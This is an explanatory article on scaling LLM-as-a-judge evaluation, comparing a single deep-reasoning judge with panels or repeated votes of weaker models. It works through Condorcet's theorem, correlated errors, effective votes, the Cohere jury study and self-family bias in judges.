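# One deep-reasoning AI judge or a panel of weaker ones: how each way of scaling evaluation works and when it wins

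## The question and the argument for one deep judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, compares or checks the output of another model. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, choose among candidate answers, supply training signals and monitor products in use, mainly because human review is slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), data scientists reviewed automated criticism of AI agents, and each recorded run took a person about 20 minutes for a customer-service task and about 30 for a coding task.

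A team that wants fewer mistakes from its AI judge can spend money in two ways. Vertical scaling improves one judge, either by using a stronger model or by letting the model reason longer before it gives a verdict. Horizontal scaling collects more judgments and combines them. The extra judgments can come from a panel (or jury), in which several different models judge the same item separately and a fixed rule merges their verdicts, or from self-consistency, which means sampling one judge several times and taking the majority verdict. People who build evaluation systems disagree about which is the better use of money, and the answer seems to depend a good deal on the task.

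### What a judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways of using a judge. One is single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one response at a time. For example, it might give a travel post about Hawaii 7 out of 10.

In pairwise comparison, an AI judge sees two responses and picks the better one. For instance, a user asks for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. One chatbot repeats a phrase about the money supply three times, while the other explains interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, the judge, prefers the second response.

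In reference-guided grading, the judge also gets a reference solution. For example, 4x³ − 9x − 14 equals 0 at x = 2, so a judge with the reference only has to check whether the chatbot answered 0.

Comparing every pair takes many more judgements as the number of chatbots grows (10 make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950), while absolute scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Adding a reference answer changes the task more than choosing between these formats does, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it the two candidate answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when asked to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution. GPT-4 misjudged one elementary problem that it could solve on its own, apparently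 because the candidate answers misled it. The case for deeper judges starts from results like these, though twenty trials on a 2023 model prove little about current systems.

### How to grade the judge

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of items with a known right answer that the judge gets right. When there is no right answer, as with the tone of a letter, researchers measure how often the judge agrees with a human. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

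Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when most items deserve the same verdict. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the human each pass 90% of answers, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

Correlation with human scores is also a common measure, but it doesn't show whether a judge gives the same scores as humans. A judge that marks every answer exactly one point too low correlates perfectly with the humans without ever agreeing with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on both correlation and kappa. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, and only 27 of those also had human-level kappas. The human annotators in that study agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.80,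 which is a more sensible target for a judge than 1. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas between 0.59 and 0.88 across ten medical studies.

Agreement with humans stops being a good yardstick once the humans are wrong, and on difficult maths or code they often are. Much of the debate therefore runs on test sets with objective labels:

- **RewardBench.** Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, paired a better and a worse response to prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, and counted how often a model scores the better one higher. Guessing earns 50%. They built it for reward models, which return a bare number and serve mainly in training, but it works for judges too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made a harder successor, mostly with one correct response among four, on which models score about 20 points lower.
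- **JudgeBench.** Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, assembled 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one correct response and one that is subtly wrong. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, so style gives little away. The judge sees each pair twice, in swapped order, and a reversed verdict counts as an error, which is why scores can fall well below 50%.
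- **ProcessBench.** Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 step-by-step maths solutions in which the judge must find the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on clean solutions, so a judge that objects to everything gets zero.

The flaw can be as small as a missing minus sign. One ProcessBench problem asks for an n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), where the right side should be negative. In the hardest part of the set, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the correct final answer contained a wrong step, which checking the answer against a reference would have missed.

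### Atla's case for one strong judge

In November 2024 Atla, a London company that trains evaluation models, published *Judge or Jury* (Maurice, 2024), a blog post in favour of vertical scaling. Maurice, who is Atla's chief executive and co-founder according to Product Hunt's *Selene by Atla*, says near the start that the company has "a dog in this fight" because it chose to train one large general-purpose evaluator. That evaluator went on sale three months later as Selene 1 (Atla, *Frontier AI needs frontier evaluators. Meet Selene*, 2025).

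The argument is that small models reason less well than large ones, so their critiques can mislead. Judging complex work takes reasoning, and will take more of it as developers turn from single answers to agents, AI systems that act over many steps. One strong judge will therefore out-reason many weak ones. Maurice compares this to choosing between one great mathematician who thinks about a problem for an hour and several good ones who answer in five minutes and average their results. The post concludes that for complex tasks, "depth of reasoning often wins".

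Maurice was replying to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Cohere that found a panel of three smaller models to be a better and cheaper judge than GPT-4. Maurice distrusts that result, partly because GPT-3.5 did better in the study than the stronger GPT-4. But the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the study left maths and reasoning, the tasks the analogy is about, for later work.

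Much of the post is about engineering. Each model in a panel may react differently to the same prompt, so a team has to tune several prompts whenever its criteria change. Atla had tried something similar, fine-tuning a separate model for each customer's use case, but the customer had often moved on by the time the model was ready. Maurice also cites the 2009 Netflix Prize, which went to a combination of more than 100 algorithms that Netflix never put into service because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the effort. This is odd evidence for depth, since the combination won the prize on accuracy.

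Maurice does see a use for juries in live products, where delay matters. A group of small, narrowly focused models could quickly filter out the worst responses or enforce specific rules. He uses "jury" slightly differently from the Cohere study. His jury divides the work among specialists that typically check one criterion each, while Verga and colleagues had every model judge the same item and then pooled the scores. The mathematicians in the analogy all work on one problem, so the analogy applies to the Cohere kind of jury and has little relevance to Maurice's.

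Maurice reports no experiment, but JudgeBench results can be used to check the premises. Within one model family, smaller models do judge hard material less well. With the same prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 40.9% at 8 billion parameters, 52.3% at 70 billion and 56.9% at 405 billion. But the argument depends on the small models being weak judges, and a small model trained for judging need not be weak. An 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 62.3%, above the largest Llama 3.1 model without that training. Two months after the post, Atla's own *Selene 1 Mini* (Sashank, 2025) presented an 8-billion-parameter judge that, by the company's figures, beat GPT-4o on RewardBench.

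The premise that evaluation takes reasoning has better support. Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the underlying problems, and for three of them overall accuracy at solving was within about two points of accuracy at judging (GPT-4o scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge). The gaps were larger within subjects, with the models generally judging better than they solved in maths and worse in coding.

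The argument's weak point is its last step. Even if each small model reasons worse and the task requires reasoning, it doesn't follow that a group of them does worse than one large model. That depends on how much worse each member is, whether the members fail on the same items, and how the group handles disagreements.

### Taking the analogy apart

The comparison between mathematicians is persuasive partly because the two cases differ in so many ways. One great mathematician works for an hour, while several good ones work for five minutes and take an average. If the great mathematician wins, nobody can tell which of these differences was responsible.

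The budgets are also unequal. Five good mathematicians at five minutes each spend 25 minutes in total, while the great one spends 60, which would be enough for twelve people at five minutes each. Even that assumes a great mathematician's minute costs the same as a good one's, and stronger language models usually cost more per token (a word or part of one). At the time, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, many times the price of small models.

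Averaging is also an odd way to combine mathematicians' judgments. Suppose a proof contains an error, and each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of spotting it. A majority vote catches the error about one time in six. If the proof is instead rejected as soon as any reviewer objects, the same five people catch the error more than four times in five, though they also reject more sound proofs. Both figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a condition the analogy leaves out. Five reviewers who learned from the same textbook may all miss the same step.

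What remains is a set of narrower questions, each of which an experiment can answer:

1. If one model reasons for longer, does it judge better?
2. If a stronger model takes its place and reasons for the same length of time, how much does that add?
3. Do repeated votes from one model help, and for how many votes?
4. When different models vote, how often are they wrong on the same items, and which rule combines them best?
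5. For the same total cost, which arrangement makes the fewest errors?

The first of these is easy to isolate, because several models have an adjustable effort setting. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini on JudgeBench at low, medium and high effort and measured accuracies of 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9%. From low to high effort, accuracy rose by 20 points on the reasoning items and by 17 on coding, but by under 5 on knowledge and on maths. More effort also made the same judge more reliable in *Counsel*, by Pisupati and colleagues. Based on the totals they report, human reviewers endorsed 35% of the criticisms that the open model GPT-OSS-120B made at low effort and 58% of those it made at high effort. They compared only single judges, so their data can't show how panels would perform.

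Longer reasoning and a better model are not dependable substitutes for each other. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that reasoning effort made a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B and almost none for Google's Gemini. In the same tests, on 200 cases, the best cheap judges were not measurably worse than the leading models at passing or failing a proof, but the leading models' rankings of proofs were closer to human rankings. Comparisons can also obscure the effect of longer reasoning by limiting it. Atla placed Selene 1 above OpenAI's reasoning models on average across 11 benchmarks, but capped those models at 2,048 tokens of output per task. That cap allows only fairly short reasoning, so the ranking probably reflects specialised training more than depth of reasoning.

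Quick judges, the five-minute judges of the analogy, have become much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that JEV, a judge that returns only a decision, typically in about 150 milliseconds, scores 78.6% on JudgeBench, and that open models score up to 82.6%. o3-mini needed medium to high effort to reach roughly this range, though the strongest reasoning judges remain ahead. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that quick judges come close to a reasoning judge on correctness, at roughly one-sixteenth of the cost, if they have a reference answer generated once for each prompt. The analogy doesn't cover this arrangement, where the problem is solved once and each later check takes little work. On long inputs, however, even the best quick judges trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

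## What averaging removes from judging errors and what it leaves

The mathematical argument for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved that a large enough jury of mediocre voters will almost always reach the right verdict if the voters meet a few conditions. LLM judges often violate these conditions, and how much a panel gains depends on which ones they violate.

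### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. An odd number of people vote, and the majority decides. Each person votes correctly with the same probability p, and the votes are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the group grows.

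If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78.4%. Five such judges reach 83.7%, seven reach 87.4% and nine reach 90.1%. Under these assumptions, a large enough panel is more accurate than any single judge who is less than perfect.

The gain comes entirely from close votes. If two judges join a panel of five, they can change the result only when the first five split three to two. Both newcomers must be right to overturn a wrong majority, and both must be wrong to overturn a correct one. Taken together, these cases change accuracy by 10 × (p(1 − p))³ × (2p − 1). At p = 0.7 that is 3.7 percentage points, the step from 83.7% to 87.4%. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the general rule for going from 2n + 1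 votes to 2n + 3:

change in accuracy = C(2n + 1, n + 1) × (p(1 − p))ⁿ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

Here C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1. Only the last factor can be negative, which happens whenever p is below one half, and every extra pair of judges then makes the panel less accurate. Nine judges who are each right 45% of the time produce a correct majority only about 38% of the time.

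Judges commonly do worse than a coin toss on particular items, though usually not over a whole test set. GPT-4, for example, accepted most of the wrong maths answers in the study by Zheng and colleagues. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example of how this happens. A coding assistant refuses to paste a secret key into the chat, but while refusing it reveals a hidden instruction that it should have kept private. The judge has to check whether the assistant kept the instruction private, and it answers yes because the assistant refused to reveal the key. A judge that makes this mistake once will probably make it on most attempts.

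### Easy and hard items

Real test sets contain items of both kinds. Suppose 80% of the items are easy, with each judge right 90% of the time, and 20% are hard, with each judge right 30% of the time. The judges still vote independently on every item.

| Judges | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 82.6% |
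| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 82.3% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 81.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five judges. Going from one judge to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on easy items and lowers it by 8.4 on hard ones, but easy items are four times as common, so the gain far outweighs the loss. With five judges, accuracy on easy items can barely rise further, while accuracy on hard items can still fall by 16 points. Going from five judges to seven raises overall accuracy by about 0.5 points through the easy items and lowers it by about 0.7 through the hard ones. As more judges are added, the panel approaches getting every easy item right and every hard item wrong, which gives an overall accuracy of 80%, still slightly better than one judge.

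For language models, this point goes back to *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, GPT-3.5 checked 500 factual claims, and a majority vote over 2 to 1,000 calls decided the verdict on each. As the number of calls grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, because extra calls helped on easy claims but hurt on hard ones. On one hard claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so more calls made that wrong verdict more likely to win the vote.

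Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for the best number of votes when there are two levels of difficulty. For the 80/20 example it gives 4.9, which rounds to the five judges in the table. The formula gives the right answer here, but the general conditions in their Theorem 2 wrongly imply that accuracy keeps rising in the same example, because an inequality in the proof is reversed.

Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most individual problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tests small Qwen and Llama models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. A few very large gains, of up to 70 points, outweighed the losses. On the problems where voting hurt, a strong majority was a sign of a consistent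 mistake. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the arithmetic is the same for judges.

A judge's accuracy with a single vote is a poor guide to its accuracy with more. Liu constructs several sets of items on which a judge is right exactly 75% of the time with a single vote. In one, the judge is right 90% of the time on most items and 40% of the time on the rest, and accuracy peaks near 79% at five votes before falling towards 70%. In another, the judge is always right on about half the items and right 51% of the time on the others. Accuracy then rises towards 100%, but nine votes only bring it to 75.7%. Collecting five votes per item on a labelled test set is enough to work out the accuracy of any panel of up to five votes, but not, in general, that of a panel of seven.

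The more accurate of two judges on a single vote may therefore be the less accurate one when each votes nine times. A judge that is right on 75% of items and never changes its verdict on an item would stay at 75% accuracy however often it voted. A judge with a 70% chance of being right on every item would start lower but reach 90% with nine votes. Liu's earlier paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), reports such a reversal, in which the model with lower accuracy on one call overtook the other after voting.

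The 50% threshold applies only to choices between two options. If a judge has to pick the best of three responses and is right 40% of the time, the outcome depends on where the other 60% of its votes go. If they all go to one wrong response, a large vote will pick it. If they split evenly between the two wrong responses, the correct one wins with 40% against 30% and 30%. Voting is therefore safer when a judge's errors are spread across several wrong answers than when they concentrate on one.

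### Averaging numerical scores

Many judges return a score instead of a verdict, so a panel can report the average score. Suppose each judge's score equals the true quality of the response plus two errors. The first is a bias b that is the same for all judges and all items. For example, every judge might score half a point too high. The second error varies from item to item, with mean zero, variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two judges.

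When k judges average their scores, the bias stays at b, because the average of k identical numbers is the same number. The varying errors partly cancel. The variance of their sum contains k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different judges. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, and adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

error = b² + σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

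Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use a closely related formula to compare a large panel with human annotators. A rearrangement makes it easier to read:

error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. The squared bias stays, and so does the correlated part of the variance.

In an illustrative panel, each judge has a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between judges is 0.4. The fixed part of the panel's error is 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.65, and the part that shrinks is 0.6 divided by the number of judges. The error is 1.25 with one judge, 0.85 with three and 0.72 with nine, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.65. A single better judge with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.49 has an error of 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53, which is lower than the panel's error at every size, even though averaging removes nearly half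 of that error.

When judges have different biases, b in the formula becomes the panel's average bias. If one judge scores too high and another too low, their biases partly cancel. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested this on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Groups of three judges, each using a different model, had 37.0% less bias on average than single judges for sentiment and 34.6% less for toxicity. A panel can therefore reduce the quirks of individual models, but not the bias that all its members share.

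A shared preference for long answers adds to both fixed terms. It raises scores on average, which adds to b, and it raises them more for some responses than for others, which adds to the correlation.

Shared errors are also hard to detect from a panel's scores. The spread of the judges' scores on an item depends only on (1 − ρ)σ², the part that averaging removes. Five judges who all give a response 8 out of 10 may have recognised its quality, or they may all have liked its formatting. *VoirDire* (2026) proves that judges' outputs alone can't distinguish between these two explanations. It proposes changing a superficial feature of a response, comparing the scores before and after, and giving less weight to judgments that change as a result. Human labels on a sample of items would also expose a shared bias, provided the labellers don't share it.

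### Effective votes

The correlation term leads directly to a simple measure of how much a panel is worth. With independent judges, the variance of the average would be σ²/m for a panel of m. Setting this equal to σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s because people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to LLM judges. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, the upper limit for any number of equally correlated judges.

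| Correlation between judges | 3 judges | 9 judges | 30 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 30.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The lower rows are realistic. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.21 among ten. *RoPoLL* (2026) takes 0.3 to 0.5 as typical for judges built on different models and concludes that judges beyond the second or third add essentially nothing, which is slightly too strong. At a correlation of 0.4, going from three judges to nine still raises the effective votes from 1.7 to 2.1 and lowers the error in the illustrative panel from 0.85 to 0.72, though this may not be worth three times the money.

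*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out that judges' errors are correlated partly because some items are harder than others. In the 80/20 example, the judges vote independently on each item, but they tend to fail together across the whole set because they all struggle with the hard items. Their errors have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.0576 and a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, so their correlation is about 0.34. Under the Kish formula, nine of these judges would count as 2.4 effective votes.

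The formula's main limitation is that it describes the variance of an average, which can behave quite differently from the accuracy of a majority vote. In the example, the number of effective votes keeps rising towards 3 as more judges join, but majority accuracy falls beyond five judges. The formula also leaves out shared bias, so a panel with nine effective votes can still be badly wrong. Even for one panel, the number of effective votes depends on what the researcher measures. Li and colleagues found that the same 32 judges were worth about two votes on one measure and between 4 and 6.5 on another.

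A more direct approach is to include the correlation in the majority calculation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) does this by letting the chance of a correct verdict vary between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose spread depends on the correlation ρ. Its predictions of panel accuracy were off by less than two percentage points at worst. For judges who are right 70% of the time and have a correlation of 0.4, the method predicts that a panel of nine will be right 73.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% if the judges were independent. Adding more judges cannot raise the panel's accuracy past a limit just under 75%.

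### When one better judge beats every panel

For numerical scores, the comparison is between the single judge's error and the part of the panel's error that never shrinks. Let the single judge have bias B and variance S². It beats every finite panel of the weaker judges, as long as their errors aren't perfectly correlated, if

B² + S² ≤ b² + ρσ²

If the weaker judges have no shared bias, the condition is that the single judge's squared error is at most ρ times that of one panel member. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is two-fifths, which a better model could plausibly meet. At a correlation of 0.1, it falls to a tenth. If the panel's errors are completely independent, no imperfect judge meets the condition, which agrees with Condorcet's jury theorem.

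A single judge that just misses the condition may still be the better value. If the strong judge in the earlier example had an error of 0.70 instead of 0.53, a panel of twelve would match it and a panel of thirteen would beat it. The panel of twelve would be cheaper only if each member cost less than a twelfth as much as the strong judge.

To win on verdicts, the single judge has to be more accurate than the panel at its best size, which may not be its largest. In the 80/20 example, it must exceed the 82.6% accuracy of a five-judge panel, even though a very large panel would be only 80% accurate. An accuracy of 75% is enough to beat a panel of the correlated judges who are each right 70% of the time.

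One way to reach such a figure is to do better on the items the weaker judges usually get wrong. Suppose a stronger model, or the same model after longer reasoning, is right on 60% of its attempts at the hard items instead of 30%, and does no better on the easy ones. A single vote from it is then 84.0% accurate overall, already higher than any panel of the original judges can reach. More votes now help on the hard items too, because the model is right more than half the time on every item. Nine votes, if independent on each item, raise accuracy to 94.6%.

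## Panels of smaller models from different makers

A panel works best when its members are individually good and fail on different items. Nobody knows in advance which items a model will get wrong, so developers usually pick models from different companies and hope that different training leads to different mistakes.

### How a panel reaches a verdict

Each model gets the same prompt, which contains the question, the answer under review and sometimes a reference answer. No model receives another's verdict. The developer chooses the rule for combining the verdicts.

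With right-or-wrong verdicts, the usual rule is a majority vote. A developer can also demand unanimity, or accept an answer as soon as one judge does. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 21.6% |
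| All three must accept | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| One acceptance is enough | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Only the majority vote improves on a single judge in both columns. Requiring a unanimous vote lets very few bad answers through but rejects more than a quarter of the good ones, which is tolerable if a person reviews the rejected answers. Accepting an answer on one vote makes sense for early screening, where nobody will see a rejected answer again.

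*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compared four ways of combining labels from fine-tuned judges, which gave each point in a legal answer a colour. Under the best rule, which scored 0.852, a point was labelled red if any judge chose red, and otherwise got the majority label.

A panel that gives numerical scores can combine them by taking the mean or the median. If three judges give an answer 5, 4 and 1, the mean is 3.3 and the median is 4. The mean reflects how low the third score is, which helps if that judge has found a real flaw and hurts if it has misread the answer. The mean also gives the most influence to the judge that uses the widest range of scores.

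The choice between the median and the mean matters little when the judges agree. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored the output of diagnostic models, and the three agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage over the mean. The jury's scores generally matched those of medical experts well, but the jury was consistently stricter. The researchers dealt with this shared bias by calibrating the jury on 300 expert scores.

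### The Cohere study

The best-known case for panels is the study by Verga and colleagues that Atla's chief executive set out to answer. Their panel consisted of Cohere's own Command R (35 billion parameters), Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, then the default judge.

Five of the six datasets contained factual questions. In three of them (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a version of HotpotQA), the model that answered worked from the results of a single search. In the other two (Bamboogle and a second version of HotpotQA), it had to search several times and put the findings together. Cohere's annotators decided whether each answer contained the reference answer. The AI judges had to make the same decision, and the panel's verdict was the majority's. These are the judges' kappas with the humans, with exact match, a simple search for the reference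 text inside the answer, as a baseline:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, one search | Bamboogle | HotpotQA, several searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.886 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.849 |
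| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.871 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets where both served as judges, by between 0.037 and 0.136.

The sixth dataset used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Each judge scored the chatbots' responses from 1 to 5 against those of a fixed baseline model. Three judges often produced no majority on this scale, so Verga and colleagues averaged their scores. The panel's ranking of the chatbots had a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with the ranking from the site's users, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking. On Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of chatbots are in the same order in both rankings, the panel scored 0.778 and GPT-4 0.667.

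The difference is smaller than it looks, because nine chatbots form only 36 pairs. These values of tau mean that the panel put 32 pairs in the same order as the users did, and GPT-4 put 30. One of GPT-4's mistakes was ranking another version of GPT-4 second, when the users ranked it fourth.

Verga and colleagues also checked whether each judge's scoring errors were similar across chatbots. A judge that adds three points to every chatbot's accuracy doesn't change the ranking, but one that adds ten points to some and none to others can reverse it. On HotpotQA with several searches, the panel's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 across chatbots, the smallest of any judge in that test. GPT-3.5 had the largest, at 6.1. This result shows that a panel is more consistent than its members, but not whether it is more consistent than a stronger model, because GPT-4 wasn't among the judges.

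The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo at 2024 prices. Running all three models cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers expected the panel to be faster too, since the three models can run at the same time, but they didn't measure this.

### How much the voting added

Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from how well its members judged individually. Haiku and GPT-3.5 each beat GPT-4 alone on all three datasets. On Natural Questions, Haiku was 0.122 ahead of GPT-4, and combining the panel's votes added another 0.014.

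On three of the five question-answering datasets, including both versions of HotpotQA, the best member did slightly better than the panel. But the best member was sometimes Haiku and sometimes Command R. Averaged over the five datasets, the panel's kappa was 0.861, Haiku's was 0.853 and Command R's was 0.844. On these tasks, the panel's main benefit was that nobody had to know beforehand which member to trust. The evidence for voting itself is stronger on Chatbot Arena, where no member's Pearson correlation exceeded 0.883.

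GPT-4's low scores may also reflect the task. Exact match did better than GPT-4 on Natural Questions, which suggests that the work was closer to matching text than to weighing an argument. In one worked example from the judges' prompts, the question is the area of the most populous city in Punjab. The answer gives two figures from different sources, 3,767 and 310 square kilometres. The reference answer is 310, and the example counts the answer as correct. A judge that considers whether the answer makes sense could easily mark it wrong.

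Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was doing this, and tried several prompts on Natural Questions. GPT-4's kappa was 0.518 without worked examples, 0.627 with the standard prompt, and 0.725 with a prompt that told it not to overthink the task or worry about whether the answer was true in the real world. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found something similar in small judges that check maths solutions against a reference. Eight of the 13 models tested both ways were more accurate when they gave a one-word verdict than when they reasoned first.

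The panel did worse with the prompt that suited GPT-4. GPT-3.5's kappa fell to 0.509 and the panel's fell to 0.699, below GPT-4's 0.725. If each side uses its better prompt, the panel still wins by 0.763 to 0.725, but that gap is less than a third of the original. Haiku alone reached 0.757 with GPT-4's prompt, which is 0.006 below the panel's best score, and a difference that small means little on fewer than 700 answers.

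These figures support Maurice's criticism that the researchers had struggled to get GPT-4 to do well, and his warning that models in a panel can react differently to the same prompt. He also treated GPT-3.5's win over GPT-4 as a reason for doubt, but that argument is weaker, because general ability is evidently a poor guide to how closely a judge will match human scores. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o at judging debate speeches. In *Judge's Verdict*, GPT-4 came 32nd of 54 judges by correlation with human scores, 12 places behind OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters, and the chat version of GPT-5 came 33rd.

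None of this contradicts Maurice's main claim about complex work, because the Cohere study left out maths and reasoning. He also argued that falling prices would make the savings from a panel less important. That is true for a team with a few thousand items to judge, but a team that judges every response in a busy product would still notice a sevenfold difference in cost.

### Preference for a model's own family

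Maurice and the Cohere researchers agree that a panel can dilute the preferences of individual models. In the Cohere study, panel members were the most generous judges of their own answers on Bamboogle. This bias is a problem when a judge also competes in the ranking, and it extends to models from the same family.

This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's responses simply because they are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare those families' responses to 194 prompts. On a simple count, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's responses over those of other families by 16 points, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the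 same family. Qwen's responses won 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The difference was the same for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

A likely explanation is familiarity. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, assigning each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since some other property of the text could make it both easier to predict and more likely to be preferred.

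A panel reduces the advantage a response gets from a related judge, which averaged 6.7 points. In a panel with one judge from each of the four families, the related judge has a quarter of the weight, so the advantage falls to about 1.7 points. If Qwen's and Gemma's responses compete, each has one related judge on the panel, and the two advantages nearly cancel.

Family preferences stop cancelling out when only one competitor has a judge from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that such panels disagreed with the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because replacing a judge changes other things too. A panel made up only of Gemma disagreed with the balanced one in 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma tended to choose whichever response came first.

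Gemma was the worst case of a common problem, sensitivity to the order of the responses. Across all four judges, swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random uncertainty alone would change it in at most 50%, because a judge that independently picks a given response with probability p each time reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p). A higher rate means that the order itself influences the verdict. Showing each judge both orders helps, though it doubles the number of judgments, while adding more models doesn't help if they all favor the first response.

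A balanced panel can also be fair without being accurate. On 266 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, the panel matched their verdict 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

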